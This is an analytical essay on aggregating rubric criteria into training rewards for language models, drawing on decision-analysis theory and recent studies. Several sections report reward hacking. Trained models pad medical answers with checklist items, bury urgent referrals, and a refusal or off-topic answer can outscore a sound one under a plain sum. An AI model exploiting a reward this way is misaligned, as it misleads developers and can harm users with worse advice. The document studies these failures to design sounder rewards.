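Zheng and colleagues separate such models by giving no credit for the first nine criteria met and equal credit for each one from the tenth to the thirtieth. The first model then scores 26% and the second 5%. The researchers chose ten as the threshold because physicians' responses met 10.2 criteria on average. The eleven models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. Every criterion still counts equally towards the threshold, so a response can reach it while missing an essential safety warning. The researchers leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

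### Criteria to keep as guards

Relevancy analysis, PVL and dominance all measure the loss on options that already exist. That was reasonable in the Swiss case, because all 13 wastewater systems kept biocides out of groundwater equally well and dropping that criterion would not change how they performed. But a model in training produces new responses in reaction to the reward formula, so dropping a criterion can change how well its responses meet that criterion.

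Suppose the political assistant starts out reserved, and none of its sampled responses urges a view on the user. Every response scores 100 for restraint, so the range is zero. Removing the criterion would not change the ranking, lose any value or cause a dominance error, so by every test so far, the developer can drop it.

Later in training, the assistant produces response B, which ends by recommending a party, and an otherwise identical version without the recommendation. With all four criteria, B scores 81.25 and the shorter version scores 93.25, so training favours leaving the recommendation out. Without the advocacy criterion, both score 92.06 and training favours neither. If the judge then gives B one extra point for answering the question, because a recommendation sounds decisive, training favours recommending a party.

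B narrowly beat A because its better research made up for its advocacy. During training, however, the model can learn to keep the research and drop the advocacy, if something in the reward favours doing so. A criterion that doesn't change which of two existing answers wins can therefore still guide the model towards a response better than either.

MCDA's distinction between local and global scales provides part of the solution. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the options being compared, while a global scale runs from the worst to the best possible outcome. For a reward, the developer can rate each criterion's relevance on both scales by estimating how much current responses differ on it and how far training could change performance on it. The ratings below are invented.

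| Candidate criterion | Importance | Range in current responses | Relevance now | Range that training could reach | Relevance in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Very high | High | 0.75, very high | Very high | 1.00, very high |
| No unrequested advocacy | High | Low | 0.19, moderate | Very high | 0.75, very high |
| No invented quotations | Very high | Low | 0.25, moderate | Very high | 1.00, very high |
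| Consistent spelling | Low | Moderate | 0.13, low | Moderate | 0.13, low |

The criteria on advocacy and invented quotations are worth keeping as guards. The developer can keep or drop the spelling criterion without much harm. The range of responses that training could reach is hard to estimate, since nobody has seen them. For each criterion the developer might drop, they can ask whether a response could score higher on another criterion by doing worse on that one. For example, invented quotations would make a summary of each side more vivid, which might raise its score elsewhere. The developer can also write a few such responses by hand and check whether the remaining criteria would reward them.

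The case for guards rests mainly on how training works, and direct experimental evidence for it is thin. The nearest parallel is in research on algorithms that search for new solutions. *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization* warns that the search may miss the solution a person would like best if the algorithm leaves out objectives they care about, and that evaluating objectives nobody cares about wastes resources. Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that a list of objectives may have to change when people develop new options during the analysis, but their two cases did not test this.

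Gaebler and colleagues dropped most of the rubric items on which sampled responses hardly differed, in line with MCDA guidance. Training on a fixed pool of responses limited the risk of dropping them, but some might have been needed with full reinforcement learning.

As long as every response passes, a guard with a weight of 0.15 adds the same 15 points to each and has no effect on what the model learns. But the judge still has to score it, and if the judge sometimes mistakes a fair summary of a party's case for advocacy, the guard will penalise good responses at random. With dozens of guards, these errors could obscure the differences that matter. An alternative that needs less judging is to score a guard on a small sample throughout training and add it to the reward once responses begin to fail. The model may have learned the fault by then, so this works better for faults that are easy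 to reverse than for faults such as invented quotations, which could mislead many users before anyone notices.

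## Testing whether the scores can be added up

When a developer adds the scores, a response can fail one criterion completely and still beat a response that does reasonably well on all of them. Suppose a user asks the political assistant whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and the assistant declines to discuss it. A lenient judge could give this refusal full marks on three of the four criteria, because it makes no false claims, misrepresents neither side and doesn't push a view, and 0 on the fourth, answering the question. Another response answers reasonably well and scores 0.7 on all four. With equal weights, the refusal gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 and the answer gets 0.70, so training favours refusing. If the developer multiplies the scores instead, the refusal gets 0 and the answer gets 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

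The problem remains even with a stricter judge, who would give the refusal nothing for fair statement because it states neither side. An accurate, fair and restrained history of minimum wage laws deserves full marks on every criterion except answering the question, and it also beats the sound answer by 0.75 to 0.70.

Changing the weights can protect some of the four criteria, but not all of them. A response that fails one criterion completely and is perfect on the rest scores 1 − w, where w is the weight of the failed criterion. The sound answer beats it only if w is above 0.30. Four weights that add up to 1 can't all be above 0.30, so there is always at least one criterion that a response can fail completely and still win.

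### When a sum can represent someone's values

A weighted sum is suitable if it orders responses as the person whose values it represents would order them. The theory of when this is possible is called conjoint measurement, and Bouyssou traces it to Debreu in economics and to Luce and Tukey in psychology. In its central model, which Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, introduce for decision analysts, a person considers response x at least as good as response y exactly when:

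Σ vᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σ vᵢ(yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is how well x does on criterion i, and the function vᵢ converts that performance into value. In a rubric, vᵢ is the score multiplied by its weight. The representation theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist under these conditions:

- The person can compare any two responses, and the comparisons are consistent: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
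- At least three criteria matter to the person.
- The criteria are mutually preferentially independent. For any group of criteria, the person's preferences among responses that differ only within that group stay the same wherever the other criteria are fixed.
- Two technical conditions hold. Performance varies finely enough for a change on one criterion to offset a change on another, and no improvement is infinitely more valuable than another.

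Four criteria form 14 groups that would need checking. Under the same conditions, checking the three pairs that include accuracy is enough, because independence of overlapping groups implies independence of the rest.

With only two criteria, independence is too weak. It requires only that the person's preferences on each criterion stay the same whatever the level of the other. Suppose the criteria are accuracy and fairness, and a person is indifferent within each of these pairs:

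- low accuracy with medium fairness, or medium accuracy with low fairness;
- medium accuracy with high fairness, or high accuracy with medium fairness.

If the scores are added, it follows that low accuracy with high fairness is exactly as good as high accuracy with low fairness. A person who prefers the more accurate response here still always wants more of both qualities, but no sum fits their choices. The Thomsen condition rules out such cases by requiring this last indifference to follow from the other two. With three or more criteria, independence implies the condition, because the person can measure steps on two criteria against the same step on a third.

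Even if the theorem applies, it does not justify adding a judge's raw marks. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that analysts choose the functions vᵢ so that the values add up. In their example, someone prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but three of each to six pairs of trousers. Adding up quantities cannot reproduce both preferences, but adding values that level off can, for instance if three pairs of trousers are worth 5, six pairs are worth 6 and three jackets are worth 4. Similarly, the tenth source in an answer may be worth much less than the first. Some apparent failures of independence therefore show only that the scale should be nonlinear.

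Bouyssou and Pirlot also note that an additive model has an equivalent multiplicative form. As long as every score is above 0, a product ranks responses exactly as the sum of the scores' logarithms does. This equivalence fails when a score is 0, because 0 has no finite logarithm. If a response that ignores the question is worthless however accurate it is, the value of accuracy depends on whether the response answers the question, so independence fails.

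A reward should reflect how much better one response is than another, because the size of the difference also matters in training. A sum can do this only if the value of a given improvement on one criterion doesn't depend on the levels of the others. This requirement is stronger than independence of the ranking, and multiplying the scores violates it even when they are all positive.

### Correlation does not test for independence

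Preferential independence can't be inferred from correlation, because it concerns what people value and correlation only describes how scores vary across responses. Fair statement and equal depth had a correlation of 0.9 in the earlier invented example, but someone might still trade one against the other at the same rate however well a response did on the other criteria. Accuracy and answering the question could be uncorrelated across a thousand responses, even if everyone agreed that accuracy is worth nothing in a response about the wrong subject.

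*A multiple criteria approach for constructing a pandemic impact assessment composite indicator* (2021), which describes a Covid-19 index for Portugal, distinguishes the two kinds of dependence. The researchers calculated correlations between the index's five criteria at two dates, but treated the choice of an additive model as a separate question. They call the subject "slippery terrain" because following the theory can lead to useless models. They add that some checks take a long time, and that the many people involved may disagree about which criteria depend on each other.

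Correlation can still affect a decision when outcomes are uncertain. *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2021) simulated choices between two drugs, with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 between benefit and risk. In six scenarios, correlation affected the recommendation more under a linear model than under a product model. It changed how often each drug ranked first, but not each model's rule for trading benefit against risk.

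### Questions that reveal a failure

To test the political assistant's criteria for independence, the developer can ask a stakeholder to compare pairs of responses:

1. Write two responses that both answer the question fully and avoid advocacy. Make one more accurate and the other fairer.
2. Adjust one of them until the stakeholder considers the two equally good.
3. Add the same voting recommendation to both, and ask again.
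4. Remove the recommendation, make both responses equally evasive, and ask again.
5. Repeat the exercise with other pairs of criteria.

If the stakeholder remains indifferent throughout, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness has passed the test. But they might say that fairness matters much more once a response tells people how to vote, since a slanted account could then sway the vote. The trade-off would then depend on how much the response advocates, and no single pair of weights on accuracy and fairness would be right for every response. To test whether the sizes of the gaps also add up, the developer can ask the stakeholder whether raising accuracy from 50 to 80 is worth as much in an evasive response as in one that answers the question.

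Asking people for weights can reveal the same failure. *Treacle and smallpox* (Morton, 2016) considers how to weigh disease severity when a health service is choosing treatments. Morton responds to a request for a swing weight on severity by saying that it depends on how well the treatment works and how many people it can help. An analyst can usually press people who answer this way for a number, but doing so ignores their warning that the scores should not simply be added up.

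Statistical methods can make the test more systematic. *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019) asked for several trade-offs between each pair of attributes, at different levels, instead of just one. It then fitted several candidate formulas, allowing for uncertainty in people's answers, to see whether the answers required a non-additive one. In four experts' assessments of the ecological state of Swiss rivers, it found non-additive functions relevant. Four experts are too few to show how common such preferences are, and they were judging rivers rather than public controversies. But the study shows that analysts can test for additivity with questions people can answer.

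Applied work seldom tests whether scores can be added. Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) observe that the large majority of applied projects use additive functions, despite a large literature on alternatives. They suggest that sums are popular because they are simple, need the fewest questions and are supported by existing software. Analysts can make independence more plausible by choosing suitable criteria, but stakeholders often choose the criteria.

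### Treacle and smallpox

Morton proposes two quick tests that need no interviews. In the treacle test, an ineffective treatment must not score higher than one that does patients some good. (Venice treacle was a popular remedy for plague in the seventeenth century.) In the smallpox test, a treatment for a disease that nobody has must not score higher than one for a disease that people have.

Many published health models could fail because they give points for the severity of the disease. Let w be the weight on severity, s the severity score of smallpox, which has been eradicated, and t the score of a milder disease that still exists. Smallpox vaccination gets w(s − t) more points for severity than a treatment for the milder disease, so it ranks higher unless the other treatment gets at least that many more points on the remaining criteria.

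Morton applies the tests to a model that an English health authority could use to set priorities. The model scores four proposals on seven criteria, including need and effectiveness.

| Version of proposal Y | Y | W | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 7.87 | 6.21 | 5.45 | 3.05 |
| Nobody has the disease | 6.09 | 6.21 | 5.45 | 3.05 |
| Nobody has the disease and the treatment does not work | 5.04 | 6.21 | 5.45 | 3.05 |

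In the last version, Y still beats Z by almost two points. Morton anticipates the objection that no health service would seriously consider such a proposal, and replies that a rule that gives absurd results in obvious cases can't be trusted in difficult ones. The objection is even weaker when the scores are used as a reward, because a model in training can come up with the equivalent of treacle on its own.

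The tests rely on people agreeing about which responses are worthless. People agree that a cure that doesn't work is worthless, but they disagree about refusals to answer political questions. Someone who thinks machines should stay out of politics may think it correct that the refusal scored higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The off-topic history of wage laws is a better test case for the political assistant, since hardly anyone would defend it.

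### What training on a sum did to medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the most direct evidence on what happens when a model is trained on a sum of scores. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, each with a checklist of criteria. One language model judged whether each response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. After 300 training steps, a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the trained model's responses on two measures from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the shared physician-consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers had kept these shared criteria out of training.

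Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer tracking only coverage would have concluded that the model had improved. When the test user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave an answer of about 10,900 characters that failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also compared whole answers without a rubric. In medicine, they chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the pairs on which they reached a stable decision.

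This happens because a sum gives the same credit for meeting a criterion whether it is hard or easy to meet. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may add no more to the score than a reminder to drink water, which the model can include in almost any answer. The model can therefore make up the points lost on a bad decision by adding advice that nobody requested.

To see whether the combining rule was responsible, the researchers kept the text of the criteria and changed how the judge applied them. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups, and the judge gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single mark. Their own method, ProRubric, also uses groups, but a language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description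 ends with a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for that group.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
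| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The new weights tripled the importance of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests, but they did not help at all. Lowering the length limit shortened answers by 42% but hardly helped either. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The trained results are averages over three runs. The pattern also appeared in the larger Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness was 29.5 with the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

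In a group, the payment for meeting a criterion depends on the rest of the group. If group k has weight Wₖ, with all the group weights adding up to 1, and the chances of meeting its criteria are independent, then raising the chance pᵢ of meeting criterion i changes the expected reward at this rate:

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = Wₖ × Π pⱼ

The product runs over the other criteria in the group. In a group of three, if the model meets two criteria with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, meeting the third adds 45% of the group's weight on average. If the model never meets one of the criteria, meeting the others adds nothing.

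### Editing answers before training

The researchers could see much of this problem without training a model. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
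| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer could drop its key recommendation, name one checklist item and still gain about 6 points, if the two effects add up. Grouping removed the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses penalised the needless test heavily. But no method deducted much for deleting the key recommendation, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers were already failing the relevant group and had no credit left to lose. Conditions that a model rarely meets do little to reward it for preserving what it already does well.

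The developer of the political assistant could run the same test in an afternoon. They would take a few hundred ordinary responses and edit each one by inserting a stock phrase about "strong arguments on both sides", deleting the actual answer, or adding a voting recommendation. Then they would check that the reward moves in the right direction.

### What the combining rule does not explain

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model's cautious answers do well on the consensus criteria but leave out most of what the case-specific ones require, so some loss of appropriateness may be unavoidable when answers say more. But ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so adding material still raises the total. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 for the model trained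 on the sum. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared whole answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model.

Part of the loss also comes from a missing criterion. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as large an improvement as grouping achieved. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers do not count this as part of their method, because the new criterion is almost the same as what the consensus criteria measure. The result still supports the explanation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which attributed a similar reversal to failures that rubrics do not mention. A developer should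 therefore look for missing criteria as well as change how the scores are combined.

The size of the loss also depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when the judge was a model related to the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's own measure). For these reasons, the ordering of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

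The effect of training on a sum varied by field. The researchers also scored answers in four fields on general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition. Training on a sum lowered these scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved, but they suggest that a writing model may work new material into the text instead of appending it. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten descriptions did better, so the wording mattered too. Political questions were not a separate field, so predicting the size of the effect for the political assistant is risky.

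### Credit for what a response leaves out

The refusal that opened this section got two of its high scores because a lenient judge gave it credit for saying nothing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit. In one of the paper's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

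To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything needed to meet the relevant criterion. GPT-4o-mini, one of their training judges, still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before the deletion. For the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their awards, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore removed more awards than deleting generic statements, but most awards did not depend on that content.

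MetaRubric gives each criterion three scores and uses the lowest:

score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is whether the response meets the requirement, coverage is whether it contains the required information or action, and support is whether the evidence backs it up. For the political assistant, a refusal has no coverage on accuracy or fair statement, so it scores 0 on both. It still deserves its 1 for avoiding advocacy, because that criterion only requires leaving advocacy out. Its total falls from 0.75 to 0.25, below the sound answer's 0.70. The off-topic history contains accurate claims and fair summaries, so the coverage check alone would not stop it from scoring highest.

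Models trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, than models trained with a fixed rubric and a standard algorithm. Other training algorithms achieved much of the same gain, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by 0.2 to 1.8 points. MetaRubric also revises criteria and adjusts weights during training, and removing only its evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The deletion test is stronger evidence that the problem exists than these results are that MetaRubric fixes it.

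### Other ways to combine the scores

If independence fails, Morton recommends either redefining the criteria or changing the formula. Redefinition works well when two criteria are substitutes. For example, someone who runs or swims every morning may stop caring about a nearby pool once they live next to a park, so "close to somewhere to exercise" can replace separate criteria for the pool and the park. The political assistant could use "accurate in what it says about the question asked" and limit the fair statement criterion in the same way. The off-topic history would then lose credit on three criteria. That is appropriate for a response with no value, but a partly relevant answer would lose credit three times for one fault.

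A gate keeps the sum but makes it conditional:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ if the score on answering the question is at least 0.5, and V = 0 otherwise

A gate is easy to explain, and people can argue about its threshold openly. But responses scoring 0.49 and 0.51 may differ only by judging error, yet one gets nothing. A gate can also give the model nothing to learn from. When ProRubric put the whole checklist into a single pass-or-fail group, all the answers to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of batches. Partial credit within ProRubric's groups produced almost the same appropriateness as pass-or-fail credit (36.3 against 36.8), so a strict gate is often unnecessary.

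Morton's suggestion for health decisions is to multiply. Thailand has used a multiplicative model to select essential medicines, and Morton points out that some familiar policies already have this form. Raising the amount that a health service will pay for a year of healthy life from £30,000 to £50,000 for patients near death multiplies the value of their benefit by 5/3. With weights, the formula is:

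V = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × vₙ^wₙ

Multiplying the scores requires each scale to have a meaningful 0, at which the response is worthless. It also makes the result very sensitive to errors near the bottom of a scale. In an unweighted product, a judge who gives 0.10 instead of 0.05 doubles the overall score, just as an improvement from 0.5 to 1 would.

The minimum, V = min(v₁, …, vₙ), lets no strength make up for a weakness. But it also gives no credit for improving anything except the weakest criterion, so responses scoring (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and (1, 1, 1, 0.7) tie. (Taking the minimum across groups of people is a different decision, about whose dissatisfaction counts.)

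The Choquet integral is more flexible because it assigns a value μ to every set of criteria, so that a set can be worth more or less than its members separately. Arrange the scores from lowest to highest, v₍₁₎ to v₍ₙ₎, and set v₍₀₎ = 0. The total is:

V = Σ (v₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(Aᵢ)

Aᵢ is the set of criteria whose scores are at least v₍ᵢ₎. The full set has a value of 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its value. The formula becomes an ordinary weighted sum if each set's value is the sum of its members' values, and it gives the lowest score if every set except the full one has a value of 0. For the political assistant, the developer could assign 0.25 per criterion to any set that includes answering the question, and only 0.10 per criterion to any other set. This method requires many judgements, with 14 values for four criteria and 1,022 for ten. Allowing only pairs of criteria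 to interact reduces this to 9 and 54, but few members of the public could explain what their numbers meant.

### Drawing the dependencies as a graph

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with one particular kind of failure, in which a criterion should count only if another holds. For instance, a response should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, draws an arrow from each condition to the criterion that depends on it. It then discounts the dependent criterion according to how likely it is that the condition holds:

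qᵢ = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the judge's estimated probability that criterion i is met, and the product runs over that criterion's conditions j. λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that remains if condition j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without the condition. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with qᵢ in place of pᵢ.

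Suppose answering the question is a strong prerequisite for the political assistant's other three criteria. If we treat the invented scores as probabilities, the off-topic history's score on each of those three falls to 0.2, and its total is 0.15. The sound answer scores 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.53 on each of the three and 0.57 in total.

The next table compares the rules with equal weights, using the Choquet values given earlier. The scores in brackets are, in order, for accuracy, fair statement, no unrequested advocacy and answering the question.

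| Rule | Off-topic history (1, 1, 1, 0) | Sound answer (0.7 throughout) | Excellent answer with voting advice (1, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Sum with redefined criteria | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Sum with a gate on answering the question | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Unweighted product | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Choquet integral | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Dependency graph | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

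Every alternative to the plain sum rules out the off-topic history, but the alternatives give different scores to the excellent answer that ends with voting advice. The product and the minimum score it as worthless, which some stakeholders would support and others would find absurd. The developer should show stakeholders responses of this kind before choosing a formula, rather than simply choosing the most elegant one.

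Lv and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. GEAR averaged 72.6 and 73.9, compared with 66.4 and 66.6 for a plain sum. Hard gates did worse than the sum, at 64.0 and 64.1. This seems to conflict with the ProRubric experiments, where all-or-nothing groups did better than a sum. This may be because the hard gates in the GEAR experiments removed credit whenever the judge misjudged a single condition, whereas the judge in the ProRubric experiments considered each group as a whole. The two studies also used different models and different graphs or groupings, so we can't tell from them which approach is better.

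The calculation adds little work to training, because it processes each criterion and each arrow once. Drawing a graph for every prompt takes more work. For a contested target, the arrows need as much scrutiny as the weights. An arrow from "answering the question" to "fair statement" implies that a refusal can't be fair. If a language model draws the graph, its output would settle that question for everyone.

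### Where a simple sum is good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a linear model, which adds up weighted scores, can predict outcomes such as students' success better than experts' overall judgements, even if the weights are all equal instead of optimised. Such models work well when a higher score on each predictor goes with a better outcome whatever the other scores are. They are also consistent, while an expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

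Dawes's argument concerns predicting outcomes for people, who do not adapt to the formula the way a model in training does. The argument also doesn't show that people's values are additive. Stewart (1996) simulated additive models with omitted or overlapping criteria, but the simulated decision-makers already had additive values, so the simulation can't show how much error a sum introduces when values are not additive.

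A sum is still a good approximation of a product if all the scores stay within a narrow range. Responses scoring (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7) tie on an equal-weight sum, and their products are 0.240 and 0.235, so it makes little difference which rule the developer uses. The difference becomes large only when a response scores very low on a criterion, which a long training run can encourage.

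Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point limits the damage but also limits what it learns. With a strong penalty, the medical model trained on summed scores stayed close to its original appropriateness score, falling from 54.1 to 49.3, but its coverage rose only from 26.6 to 28.4. For the political assistant, a weighted sum is a reasonable way to choose among a fixed set of answers that all address the question. In longer training, the developer needs a separate safeguard against responses that do not address the question, and stakeholders have to agree which refusals, if any, it should allow.

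## Setting weights and testing how far they hold

How much a criterion affects the total reward depends on the range of its scores as well as its weight. In an invented example, the developer of the political assistant gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and answering the question a weight of 0.1. The responses being compared score between 0.90 and 0.95 on accuracy and between 0 and 1 on answering the question. Moving from the worst to the best score adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the total for accuracy and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for answering the question. Answering the question therefore has five times as much influence as accuracy, despite having a quarter of the weight.

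According to Montibeller's *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (2018), the most common mistake in setting weights is to treat them as "direct importance", without regard to the range each criterion covers. In their 2018 meta-analysis, Marttunen and colleagues mention a wind-farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance (from 4.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale) seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant it, but may equally have compared "acceptance" with "cost" as general ideas.

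### How training changes the weights

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that if developers add several rewards together before this step, training favours the reward that varies most, so each reward's spread acts as a hidden weight on top of the one they chose. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem when developers add yes-or-no rubric marks to reward-model scores that have a larger numerical range.

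A common remedy is to standardise each reward separately before weighting it. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest image edits, does this within groups of eight samples. If all eight score the same on a reward, that reward contributes nothing.

Standardising gives each criterion's scores the same spread but doesn't settle how much that spread should matter. If seven responses score 0.95 on accuracy and one scores 0.90, the low one is 2.5 standard deviations below the average. A refusal among seven full answers gets the same standardised score on answering the question. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and answering the question 0.1, the slip in accuracy, which may only be a judging error, lowers the reward four times as much as the refusal. The Quark researchers instead measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before reinforcement learning, and keep them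 fixed. This reduces the problem if accuracy varied more widely in that first sample, and it keeps the meaning of a weight stable while the model changes.

### Swing weighting, step by step

Swing weighting asks people directly what a whole range is worth. For the political assistant, it would go like this:

1. Fix the worst and best level of each criterion, and show a sample response for each.
2. Describe a response that is at the worst level on everything.
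3. Ask which one criterion the stakeholder would most like to move from worst to best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points.
4. Ask which swing they would choose next, and how many points it deserves compared with the first. Continue to the end of the list.
5. Divide each number of points by the total.

If a stakeholder gives 100 points to accuracy, 70 each to fair statement and answering the question, and 45 to avoiding advocacy, the weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.16. These are almost the same as the weights used so far. Montibeller used this protocol in a two-day workshop that ranked dried foods by health risk and trade impact for two UN agencies. The experts compared imaginary foods, each with the highest level of one impact and the lowest level of the others.

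Montibeller also recommends checking the weights with a few direct trade-offs. Here, giving fair statement 70 points implies that improving accuracy by 70% of its range is worth as much as improving fair statement across its full range. A stakeholder who disagrees should revise the points.

The weights also need revising when a range changes. If the developer removes all evasive responses, so that the worst remaining one answers half the question, the swing on answering is worth about 35 points instead of 70. The weight on answering then falls from 0.25 to 0.14, even though people care just as much about getting an answer.

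*Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* counts the questions different methods require. For n criteria, rating each one directly takes n questions, a combined ranking and swing method takes 2(n − 1), and comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. Four criteria therefore take 4, 6 and 6 questions respectively, while twenty take 20, 38 and 190. The reviewers judge the risk of bias to be high for direct rating, moderate to high for the swing method, and low for discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between complete options and analysts infer the weights from their choices. These experiments usually need hundreds of respondents, which a company with many users can easily find, but they generally give one set of weights for the whole sample.

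### How the questions distort the answers

If people weight four criteria equally, each gets 25%. If the developer then splits one criterion into two and people again weight everything equally, each of the five gets 20%, so the split concern gets 40% in total. Real participants may not shift their weights this much, but all five splitting experiments that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed found that splitting changed the weights. Telling participants to avoid this bias did not reliably prevent it. An activist who gets the same concern onto the list under two names can therefore increase its weight without persuading anyone that it matters more.

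People also often adjust weights too little when ranges change. If a new option widens the range of costs from €100,000 to €500,000, a weight of 0.20 on cost should rise to 0.56, assuming a linear scale. Von Nitzsch and Weber found this underadjustment in experiments, though stating the ranges explicitly helps. The same error can explain the splitting bias, because half a concern covers a smaller range of consequences than the whole and should get less weight.

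Anchoring means staying too close to a starting point. Swing weighting starts from the most important criterion, and SMART, a related method, starts from the least important. In a 2021 experiment by Rezaei, where the correct weights were known, people using either method gave the less important criteria too much weight and the more important ones too little. Swing weights may therefore understate how much people's real priorities differ.

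Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found a different kind of anchoring in the trade-off method. They asked 336 people to choose between flats that differed in rent, distance to work and distance to the shops. When rent mattered most and was the reference, for example, participants started with a flat that was worst on all three and lowered its rent until it was as good as a flat with the worst rent but the best commute. If lowering the rent by a third of its range is enough, the commute has a third of rent's weight. People who stop too close to the starting rent overstate how much rent matters to them. If the least important attribute is the reference instead, the same habit inflates the weight of the middle one.

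| Reference for the trade-offs | Most important attribute | Middle attribute | Least important attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both, with weights fitted to all answers | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The same people gave the middle attribute six points more or less depending on the reference, and for one person the gap was 66 points. Sun and colleagues recommend using both references. However, weights fitted to two sets of answers tend to fall between them, so the table does not show that the compromise is closer to what people want. The task was also hard, and of the 404 people who finished, the researchers excluded 68 for giving values outside the permitted ranges or identical values throughout the questions on how they valued each attribute.

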